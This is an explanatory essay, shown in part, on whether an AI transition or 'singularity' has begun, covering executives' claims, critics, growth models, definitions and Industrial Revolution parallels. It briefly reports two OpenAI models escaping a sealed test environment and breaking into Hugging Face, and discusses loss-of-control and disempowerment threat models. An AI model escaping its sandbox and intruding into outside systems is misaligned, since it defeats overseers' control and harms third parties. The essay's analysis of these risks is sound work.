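# Has the AI transition already begun, and how could we tell?

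## The claim that an AI transition has already started

An AI transition is a lasting change, caused by artificial intelligence, in how fast the economy, science or society develops, or in who or what drives that development. Since 2025, several people who run leading AI companies have said in public that such a change is under way or very close. Most of them use the word "singularity", which usually means a point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for people to predict or follow. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computing have replied that no such change has happened, but the two sides often mean different things by "singularity".

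### What the company leaders have said

In June 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a post on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Kahn (2025) explained in *Past the event horizon?* that "takeoff" is the field's term for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman's evidence was modest. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers were using AI tools to build better AI. He granted that this was a long way from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He forecast that systems able to find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026.

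Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, also made this claim at the start of 2026. LaPresse (2026) reported that on 7 January he told a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", and called it a point of no return. By the end of the month he had softened this to "the very early stages of the singularity", in a comment on a social network for AI agents that Fortune (2026) quoted. In the summer he returned to the stronger version. Some caution about Musk's dates is warranted. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026) compared two of his forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he expected superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027.

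Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, used a weaker metaphor. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Foothills come before the mountain, so he was claiming that the singularity is near more than that it has arrived. He afterwards told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that there had been some debate about the line beforehand. In June, in a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would recognise that these had been the foothills. He added that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

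Altman spoke again on 25 July 2026, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue against this claim. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their sealed environment during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

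Then, in an interview released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) both quote the phrase, and the investment firm that produces the show posted other extracts. In the same interview, Altman treated full recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building better AI systems) as a step that the companies have yet to take, and he wanted common limits on how far it may go. Within eighteen months, he had placed the event in the past, the present and the near future. His June 2025 and December 2026 statements are compatible if a takeoff can start well before the singularity itself. His July and December statements are harder to reconcile unless the meaning of "singularity" changed in between. Sanders notes that the singularity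 has no agreed measurable threshold, which probably explains much of the inconsistency.

### The evidence Jack Clark offered

The fullest public case that the transition has started came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 17 October 2026 he gave a lecture to finance officials and economists at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok, and he published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people struggle to keep up, and said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

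Clark's argument starts from a problem in economics. For about half a century, most countries have employed more researchers while each researcher has produced less, as though ideas were getting harder to find. AI could reverse this because it can add to research labour and partly replace it. Clark thinks this has already happened in software, because Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He expects science and robotics to follow, and gave examples from 2026.

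In mathematics, AI systems had helped propose solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the seven Millennium Prize problems), the Jacobian conjecture and several questions posed by Paul Erdős, and in many cases the core insight came from the AI. In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and some drugs designed largely by AI were in trials. In robotics, AI systems could increasingly run laboratory equipment remotely, a step toward automating experiments on batteries and new materials. Clark was most impressed that the same underlying technology had produced all of these results.

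These examples are good evidence that AI can now do research at the frontier, and they bear out Altman's forecast for 2026. They are weaker evidence that science as a whole is moving faster. Code is only one input to research, and a tenfold rise in its volume could accompany a much smaller rise in useful results. Later steps, such as drug trials, can also be slow. Sanders describes a trial of rentosertib, a lung drug created with generative AI, that is to enrol 320 patients and run for 52 weeks, however quickly the molecule was found. Clark himself said people should expect the general speed-up "in the coming years". His claim is best read as saying that the cause of the speed-up is already present but most of the speed-up is still to come.

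The economic part of the lecture was also a forecast. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the event, Clark cited an internal Anthropic projection that AI could, under certain conditions, raise US output by nearly half by 2030, from a little over $30 trillion to about $44 trillion. That would require growth of 9 to 10 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. The projection assumes the technology keeps advancing. Clark also said AI remains under human control for now.

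All four speakers have a commercial interest in being believed. Musk's January statement came as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Clark spoke while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. They would have reason to talk this way whether or not it was true, so their statements count for little apart from the evidence they point to. But their interest doesn't show that they are wrong. Clark had a similar stake in March 2025, when Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* presented him as "relatively bearish" on growth from AI, so self-interest alone does not account for his change of mind. And The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips the AI boom depends on, dismisses talk of the singularity as "made up".

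### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965, long before the AI companies existed, in a paper that Marcus quotes at length in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

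The argument makes two disputable assumptions. The first is that a machine of this kind is possible, and the second, less obvious one is that each generation can improve on itself easily enough. If each step up in intelligence is much harder than the one before, the machines could keep improving without any explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its best-known modern statement in 1993. He expected progress to become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", a phrase Clark read to his audience in Bangkok. Vinge also asked how people would recognise the event, and Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* includes two of the signs he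 expected. The event would probably happen faster than any technical revolution so far, and its trigger would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

Neither sign is much use as a test. The speed of a revolution is easy to judge once it is over but hard to judge in its first year or two, and surprises are common in AI research. Vinge's condition for faster progress is also greater-than-human intelligence, whereas Clark infers faster progress from systems that reach the research frontier in some fields.

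### Exponential growth and recursive self-improvement

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every twelve months reaches 2 after one year, 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. The tenth year adds 512, as much as the quantity had reached by the end of the ninth, even though the doubling time has stayed the same.

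In slides on the Bank of England's website, the economist Anton Korinek says the computing power used to train leading models grows more than fourfold a year, doubling in under six months. He says the algorithms' efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

If the doubling time in the example shrank instead, so that the first doubling took twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, the total time would never exceed 24 months. The quantity would therefore pass every finite number before the end of the second year. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity a singularity, and the technological use of the word borrows from this. No real process could follow the curve all the way, since computing power, energy or time for experiments would run short first. But the difference between a steady doubling time and a shrinking one is central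 to the dispute. Altman described progress in his 2025 post as "one smooth curve". A smooth exponential with a fixed doubling time has no point at which a takeoff starts.

The doubling time might shrink through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Kahn describes a small working example from 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. The program is a coding agent, an AI model with software that lets it write and test programs. It takes a coding test, reads the logs of its performance, proposes one change to its own code, makes it and takes the test again. It saves versions that still work in an archive and can pick any of them to modify next. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20 to 50 percent.

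This is a limited sort of self-improvement, because the program rewrote only the software around the model, and people chose the test. Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, make this point about today's systems in general. A language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the break-in at Hugging Face did not change the model. Making a smarter model takes another training run, which people start. Riemer and Peter accept that AI already helps with parts of the work, such as generating training data and tuning prompts.

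So the loop exists in part, with people still in it. Axios reported in the summer of 2026, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because humans still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Clark seems to agree. When pressed in a June 2026 conversation published by Wisdom of Crowds, he named 2028 as the year it might arrive. The singularity he says has begun therefore does not depend on the full loop having closed, unlike Good's intelligence explosion.

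### The replies

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, answered Altman and Musk in the summer of 2026. He complains that none of the executives has defined the term, then tries several definitions and finds that none fits. He argues that growth has not escaped human control, since people could still switch the systems off, that the age of abundance Musk promises has not come, and that nobody has merged with a computer. He calls the suggestion that AI has met Good's standard, a machine far beyond any human, "laughable". He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks for AI to perform as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. By Marcus's count, AI could do at most two.

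This argument works well against anyone who claims that superintelligence is here, but less well against Clark, whose lecture came later and who says that people remain in control. Science can speed up even if no machine beats the best humans at everything. Marcus concedes that Hassabis's "foothills" is the safer description.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face incident showed bad engineering. He said the test environment was not properly sealed, although banks' regulators and health services have routinely sealed such environments for years. He saw no evidence of superintelligence in the incident. That seems right as far as it goes, because a breach depends on how well the environment is sealed as well as on the AI's ability. Crowcroft also granted that a point at which AI improves mainly through AI is "slowly arriving".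 He doubts that this is new in kind, since people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have used software to improve software since the first compilers.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says a singularity has to be good at everything and change everything, and that strength in coding and mathematical proof falls well short of that. He also warns that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point to someone standing on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes an intermediate position. The Week quotes him as seeing "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually, so that each day of work with them is like a brilliant recruit's first day on the job.

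### General-purpose technologies and the three answers

Crowcroft's remark about tools points towards a more familiar view of AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads to most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Electric light replaced gas light fairly directly, but much of electricity's value came from motors, appliances and factory layouts that other people had to invent around it. Such technologies can change a society thoroughly but take a long time to do so. Axios makes a similar point about AI: even if progress inside laboratories were explosive, companies would still have to redesign their work and governments would have to build up expertise. An IMF staff note, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), likewise holds that infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains.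 Clark goes further, suggesting that AI may change how often people invent new general-purpose technologies, which would make it more than just another one of them.

That leaves three answers. The transition may have begun, as Clark believes. If so, AI should already be measurably speeding up research, including AI research, even if the effect isn't yet visible in the wider economy. The transition may still lie ahead, because the loop of self-improvement needs people at too many points to speed up by itself. Altman's wording of December 2026 fits this answer. Marcus's view does too, but on a much longer timetable, since he expects no such moment this decade. Or AI may be an ordinary technology in the way electricity and the internet are, which is closest to Crowcroft's view. In that case, AI could still transform many jobs and industries, but only as fast as people and institutions learn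 to use it, and people would still direct the work.

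## Deciding what counts as a transition and as its beginning

People who disagree about whether the transition has begun often mean different events. Clark was talking about the pace of research, and Marcus about machines beyond human control and an age of abundance, so both could be right. At least four changes are called a transition: AI research that accelerates itself, an economy that grows in a new way, a loss of human control, and a change in everyday life. Any of these could start without the others.

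### AI research that accelerates itself

The narrowest of these changes affects only AI development. Researchers already use AI to build AI, so use alone is too weak a test. Economists who model the process put the threshold where feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, because beyond that point progress speeds up on its own.

A simple model shows what that requires. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort spent improving it, with computing power fixed. Suppose A grows at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, E rises only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases E. If E then rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ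 − β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer, and Good's intelligence explosion never happens even though AI does all the research.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for explosive growth in an economy with many research sectors. Their model includes feedback between sectors and from higher output to bigger research budgets. Growth explodes if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years.

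Korinek, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on a model for Anthropic's research institute that shows much smaller effects. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks still limit how fast research can go. They acknowledge that their model omits some of the feedback and probably gives a lower bound. The two results therefore differ largely because the models include different amounts of feedback and make different assumptions about how much physical work slows research.

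*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead measures the explosion by its result, a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. It argues that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster than that of people, so overall effort should surge once AI's total is similar in size to the human total. A century of progress is easier to picture than an exponent, but nobody could confirm it until much of the decade had passed. A company needs something it can check sooner, and Anthropic's safety policy has its own acceleration threshold.

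A month before Clark's Bangkok lecture, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) posed the explosion as a hypothetical. Clark was a co-author, as were the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

### A new growth regime

Economists usually have a wider change in mind. In 2021 the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus described an economic singularity as a boundary that computing and AI might cross, "after which economic growth will rise rapidly" as improvements cascade through the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* quotes this definition and his view at the time that the singularity was not near. Nordhaus also proposed six tests for it, such as faster productivity growth.

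"Transformative AI" is the more common term. Holden Karnofsky introduced it in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for a large grant-making foundation. Roughly, it is AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he listed three more detailed conditions, any one of which would do:

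- AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main driver.

An observer at the time could check only the condition about jobs, because the other two depend on the judgment of later historians. The jobs condition tests what AI can do, though, not whether anyone is using it that way.

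Many readers underestimated how large a change this meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death, the world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. Electrification was part of the second, so it presumably would not have met this standard. Later definitions also require speed. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) describes the transition as "occurring over a much shorter time period" than its predecessors, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now uses similar wording. An AI transition as large as the Industrial Revolution that took just as long would meet Karnofsky's definition but not the newer ones.

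Some definitions are numerical, and their thresholds differ widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical average. In the United States that average has been roughly 1 percent a year in recent decades, so the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent.

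The literature on "explosive growth" uses a much higher threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set it at growth of over 30 percent a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two or three years, according to the *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had used a slightly lower range, 20 to 30 percent, to define transformative AI, according to his full report for Open Philanthropy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) made the rule stricter by requiring gross world product to exceed 130 percent of its highest previous level, so a rapid rebound after a disaster doesn't count.

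Potlogea and Ho (2025) still use this figure in *AI and explosive growth redux*, where they contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years in total. Other projections fall between the two. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 and the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60 to 45 percent. They call these effects transformative, but that growth rate is only halfway to explosive growth. The projection Clark cited, 9 to 10 percent before adjusting for inflation, is even further below that threshold.

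The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes economic history as a few long periods, each with its own doubling time. In his preferred model, world product doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over. A mode begins to dominate when it contributes more to world product than the older modes do. This test compares the new part of the economy with the old instead of setting a fixed growth rate, so it could register a transition well before total growth reached any particular rate.

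### Losing control of the outcome

Anyone worried about catastrophe has reason to care about an earlier date, which Kokotajlo calls the point of no return in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. This is the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks it could come years before any dramatic change in world output. In three of his examples, it comes before AI rules anything. In one, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI earns so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the danger seriously.

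This definition has no numerical threshold, and it is hard to see how it could have one. It concerns what people could still achieve if they tried, so the date of the point of no return depends on who is trying and what means they have. Governments acting together might still have options long after a small group of researchers had run out. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun.

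*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops that possibility. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. If AI replaces that labour and thought, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and strikes lose their force. People's loss of influence in one system then spreads to others, for example when companies use economic power to gain political influence. This can happen without any AI plotting to bring it about. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could coincide with an economic boom,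 so strong growth is not evidence against it.

They propose measuring AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They do not propose a cut-off, and they list the location of any tipping points as a research question.

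A long decline on such measures also wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies and changed their course, so he expects AI's path to branch or even reverse. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this, arguing that firms and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, unless they coordinate internationally. The disagreement is over whether resistance can survive competition, and we can't determine that from a falling trend line.

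### A change in ordinary work and life

Most people would date the transition from the time their own work or their children's schooling changed. A possible threshold is the end of the "diffusion gap" defined in *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The gap runs from the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI actually does half of them. The post gives a 25 percent chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than ten. Karnofsky's condition about jobs would be met earlier, near the start of the gap.

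Whether we measure the transition in jobs or tasks also matters. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A threshold of half the work is therefore much easier to reach than one of half the jobs, because AI could take over part of nearly everyone's work and leave most people employed.

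Daily life could even change before the technology does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. He compares it to a bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. If he is right, announcements like Altman's may help cause a transition, though not the one they describe.

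### Four senses of "begun"

The word "begun" is about as vague as "transition". It can mean that the cause is in place, that the process feeds itself, that the effects are measurable, or that the outcome is irreversible. The electrification of the United States, for example, began at a different date under each of these meanings.

The cause of the electrical transition was in place by 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York started supplying customers with electricity. By about 1895, growth was reinforcing itself. Power companies such as Samuel Insull's in Chicago were learning that more customers, spread over more hours of the day, lowered the cost of each unit of electricity, so they could cut prices and win still more customers. The effects on productivity became measurable in the 1920s, when electric motors supplied more than half of the power in American factories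 and manufacturing productivity rose sharply. By about 1930, going back was no longer practical, because about two-thirds of homes had electricity and new factories lacked the shafts and belts that steam power needed. This last date is the least certain of the four, since no statistic shows when a return to steam stopped being realistic. Whether the electrical transition had begun by 1900 therefore depends on which of these dates counts as its beginning.

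The dates need not come in that order. Muehlhauser says in a footnote that his foundation did not necessarily expect AI's full impact within its forecast period, but saw a decent chance that the impact would be more or less "locked in" by then. Kokotajlo's point of no return also comes before the effects show. An irreversible change also need not be a very large one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that AI surveillance might irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but puts such effects far below the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

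A process can also feed itself for a long time without visibly affecting the wider economy. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He tentatively suggests that science was the new growth mode, already growing at its later speed but within an economy too large for the effect to be visible. Something similar could be true of AI now. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's muted effect on the labour market so far is equally consistent with a future of modest change and with the very start of extreme change.

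### Vagueness and thresholds

Even after we choose a sense of "transition", a gradual change may have no first day. No single electric motor turned the United States into an electrified country, just as no single grain turns a little sand into a heap. Philosophers call terms like "electrified" and "heap" vague. Some think such terms have an exact boundary that nobody can know, and others think there isn't one. Both accept that some cases are clear. The United States was not electrified in 1880, for example, but it was by 1950. The lack of a first day therefore doesn't show that a transition never happened, or justify calling the earliest hint of one its beginning.

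Hanson's work shows how far apart reasonable dates can be. Industry begins to dominate in 1903 if he simply adds the growth modes together, and in 2020 if he lets the old and new economies interact. Both models fit the same two million years of estimates, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. The date of the new mode's arrival was also much harder to estimate than its speed. When he refitted the interacting model with data only up to 1900, the estimate of industry's eventual doubling time went from 6.3 to 6.4 years, but the transition date shifted from 2020 to about 2060.

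One sensible approach is to say that a transition has begun if it meets every reasonable definition of having begun, and that it has not begun if it meets none. If it meets only some, "borderline" is an accurate answer, and more research may not improve on it.

Forecasters and governments often need a definite answer anyway, so they set a threshold. This mainly protects against changing the definition after the event, which the history of the word "singularity" suggests is a real danger. Two people who disagree can settle in advance what would prove one of them wrong. Careful wording helps, as in the rule that ignores rebounds.

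Thresholds have drawbacks, starting with the fact that any exact figure is arbitrary. If growth must reach 30 percent a year to count as explosive, a decade of 29 percent growth would remake the world without qualifying. A threshold can also miss the change it is meant to detect. The Industrial Revolution, the model for this kind of transition, never brought world growth anywhere near 30 percent a year. Thresholds based on tasks are easy to misread, because the work people do changes. Suppose someone in 1800 had set the threshold at machines doing most of the work that people then did for a living. Most of that work was farming, and in rich countries machines now do the bulk of it. The threshold would have identified a real transition, but anyone who took it to mean the end of employment would have been badly wrong. Karnofsky's list of tasks from 2016 could be misread in the same way.

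Combining the four transitions with the four senses gives sixteen separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Transition | The cause is in place | The process feeds itself | The effects are measurable | Nobody can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-accelerating AI research** | AI does a substantial part of AI research, and comparisons with and without it show real gains | Each improvement brings the next one sooner, with staff and computing power held constant | Several independent measures of AI ability bend upwards and stay there | Laboratories and governments could not stop the process even if they agreed to |
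| **New growth regime** | AI can do most paid tasks at about human cost | AI's output pays for more AI and research, and growth no longer depends on more workers | Growth stays above a stated threshold for several years, rebounds excluded | Fast growth survives a recession or a collapse in AI investment |
| **Loss of human control** | Firms and states let AI make important decisions | Those who delegate most outcompete the rest and use their gains to weaken limits | Votes, strikes and spending change outcomes less than they used to | Serious attempts to restore control fail, or no workable attempt remains |
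| **Change in work and life** | AI able to do most knowledge work is on sale at an affordable price | Firms reorganise around AI, which makes adoption easier for the next firm | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs, or employment and wages shift clearly | The old skills and workplaces have gone, and rebuilding them would cost too much |

The last column is the hardest to fill because it requires evidence about what people could do, and statistics mostly record what they have done. Musk's "point of no return" belongs in that column, while Clark's claim is about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks direct economic measures and leaves out more speculative early signs, so its evidence bears mainly on whether a new growth regime has measurable effects. If those measures stayed flat, that would be evidence against the claim that the economy has already changed, but almost no evidence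 against Clark's claim about research.

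## What people noticed during earlier technological transitions

A British economist in 1800 would have found little evidence of a new growth regime, even with the estimates historians have today. Yet some people at the time had noticed the cotton mills and were already using the word "revolution". Later, electricity and computers were also conspicuous for decades while national productivity hardly changed.

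### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo missed

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, seven years after Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine for spinning cotton, and James Watt patented his improved steam engine. Smith did not foresee a new age. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) describes how he thought England was following the path the Netherlands had taken. He used interest rates to judge how many good investments a country had left. The English government could borrow at 3 percent and the Dutch government at 2 percent, so he concluded that the Dutch were closer to their "full complement of riches", after which a country could advance no further.

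Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun the food supply. In 1817 David Ricardo argued that as farmers turn to poorer land, the returns to labour and capital must fall. Both expected growth to stop, essentially because the supply of land was fixed and nearly everything people used came from it. Making more iron, for example, took more charcoal, which required more woodland and left less land for grain.

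This was a good account of every economy up to their own time. It stopped applying because the British were replacing wood with coal and, once they had steam engines, muscle too. By the early nineteenth century they mined over 20 million tons of coal a year, about seven times as much as all of continental Europe. Smith wrote about coal mines but did not see that coal could lift the limit set by land. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley says that all three economists dismissed the possibility of what later generations called an industrial revolution. He adds that an ordinary person in the 1790s would have been astonished to hear that they were living through one.

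### Growth too slow to feel

The historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British output per head rose by 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, and that growth accelerated markedly after 1785. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts lowered the estimate to 29 percent. According to Wrigley, Crafts put growth per head at 0.01 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.35 percent from 1780 to 1801, and 0.52 percent from 1801 to 1831.

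At 0.35 percent a year, output per head takes almost 200 years to double. Over thirty years it rises by about 11 percent, and nobody could have distinguished that from the effects of harvests, wars and trade slumps. The price of wheat, for example, more than doubled between 1798 and 1801.

The older estimates were too high partly because historians had also given cotton too much weight. Harley (2013), in *British and European industrialization*, recalls that an influential index of industrial production covered only some industries. Its method implicitly treated a group of missing industries, together about as large as cotton, as if they had grown as fast as cotton. Crafts also found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to convert incomes into real terms.

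Later research has broadly upheld the lower figures. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts total factor productivity growth at 0.19 percent a year for 1801 to 1830, compared with the 1.3 percent economists had estimated forty years earlier. Steam power contributed only about 0.014 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1830.

A technology's contribution to national growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own rate of improvement. An industry that produces 2 percent of national output and raises its productivity by 10 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth.

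The historians Pat Hudson and Maxine Berg argue that recent scholars have underplayed the speed and scale of industrialisation, as Katigbak notes in *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants*. They have a point about ways of life, since a Lancashire handloom weaver in 1820 could tell without national accounts that something had happened. But their objection is to treating total output as the measure of the Industrial Revolution, and it doesn't show that growth in output was any easier to notice at the time.

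The best sign of the Industrial Revolution in the aggregate figures was arguably that real wages did not fall as the population grew. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that the population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the older economy could have supported without falling wages. On past experience, the extra people should have reduced real wages by about a quarter, but real earnings rose by about 12 percent. Nobody in 1820 could have recognised this as remarkable, because nobody had good wage statistics or a good model of what should have happened to wages.

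### The people who did notice

Early observers of the Industrial Revolution looked at one industry, cotton. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) traces their evidence to trade figures, which showed a steep rise in raw cotton imports and cotton exports, and to the new machines themselves. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote that Arkwright's machine, which could spin over 4,000 threads at once, had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". The poet Robert Southey, who disliked the results, wrote in 1812 of a "moral revolution" caused by machinery.

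For a long time, though, war was another plausible explanation. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and many people suspected that wartime conditions had inflated British manufacturing. The slumps after 1815 seemed to confirm this. Industry recovered in the early 1820s, and politicians began to treat the change as permanent. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone returning after thirty years away would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". Two years later William Huskisson, the trade minister, said he knew of nothing in the history of commerce to compare with the growth in cotton exports.

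People became convinced when a boom outlasted its supposed temporary cause. Huskisson was also early by modern estimates, since Crafts finds that total factor productivity growth did not reach 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year until the period from 1830 to 1860.

Observers could reliably infer the direction of change from the cotton industry, but not its extent. Hardy points out that sudden mechanisation describes Manchester much better than Birmingham, where industry was older and had grown more gradually. The focus on cotton also drew attention away from the earlier movement of workers into manufacturing and commerce. By 1800 only about 40 percent of England's male workers were in agriculture, compared with 65 to 80 percent on the continent.

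People noticed the Industrial Revolution before they settled on a name for it. The agricultural writer Arthur Young declared in 1788 that "a revolution is in the making" in woollens. A French envoy used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1799, and a French newspaper put it in a headline in 1827. Friedrich Engels applied it to England in 1845. It became the standard English term only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures appeared in 1884, more than a century after the water frame was invented.

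### Electricity and the redesigned factory

People readily noticed electricity, but its effect on the economy was much harder to find. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the American historian Henry Adams stood in front of the great dynamos, the machines that generate electric current, and he later wrote that he felt them as a moral force.

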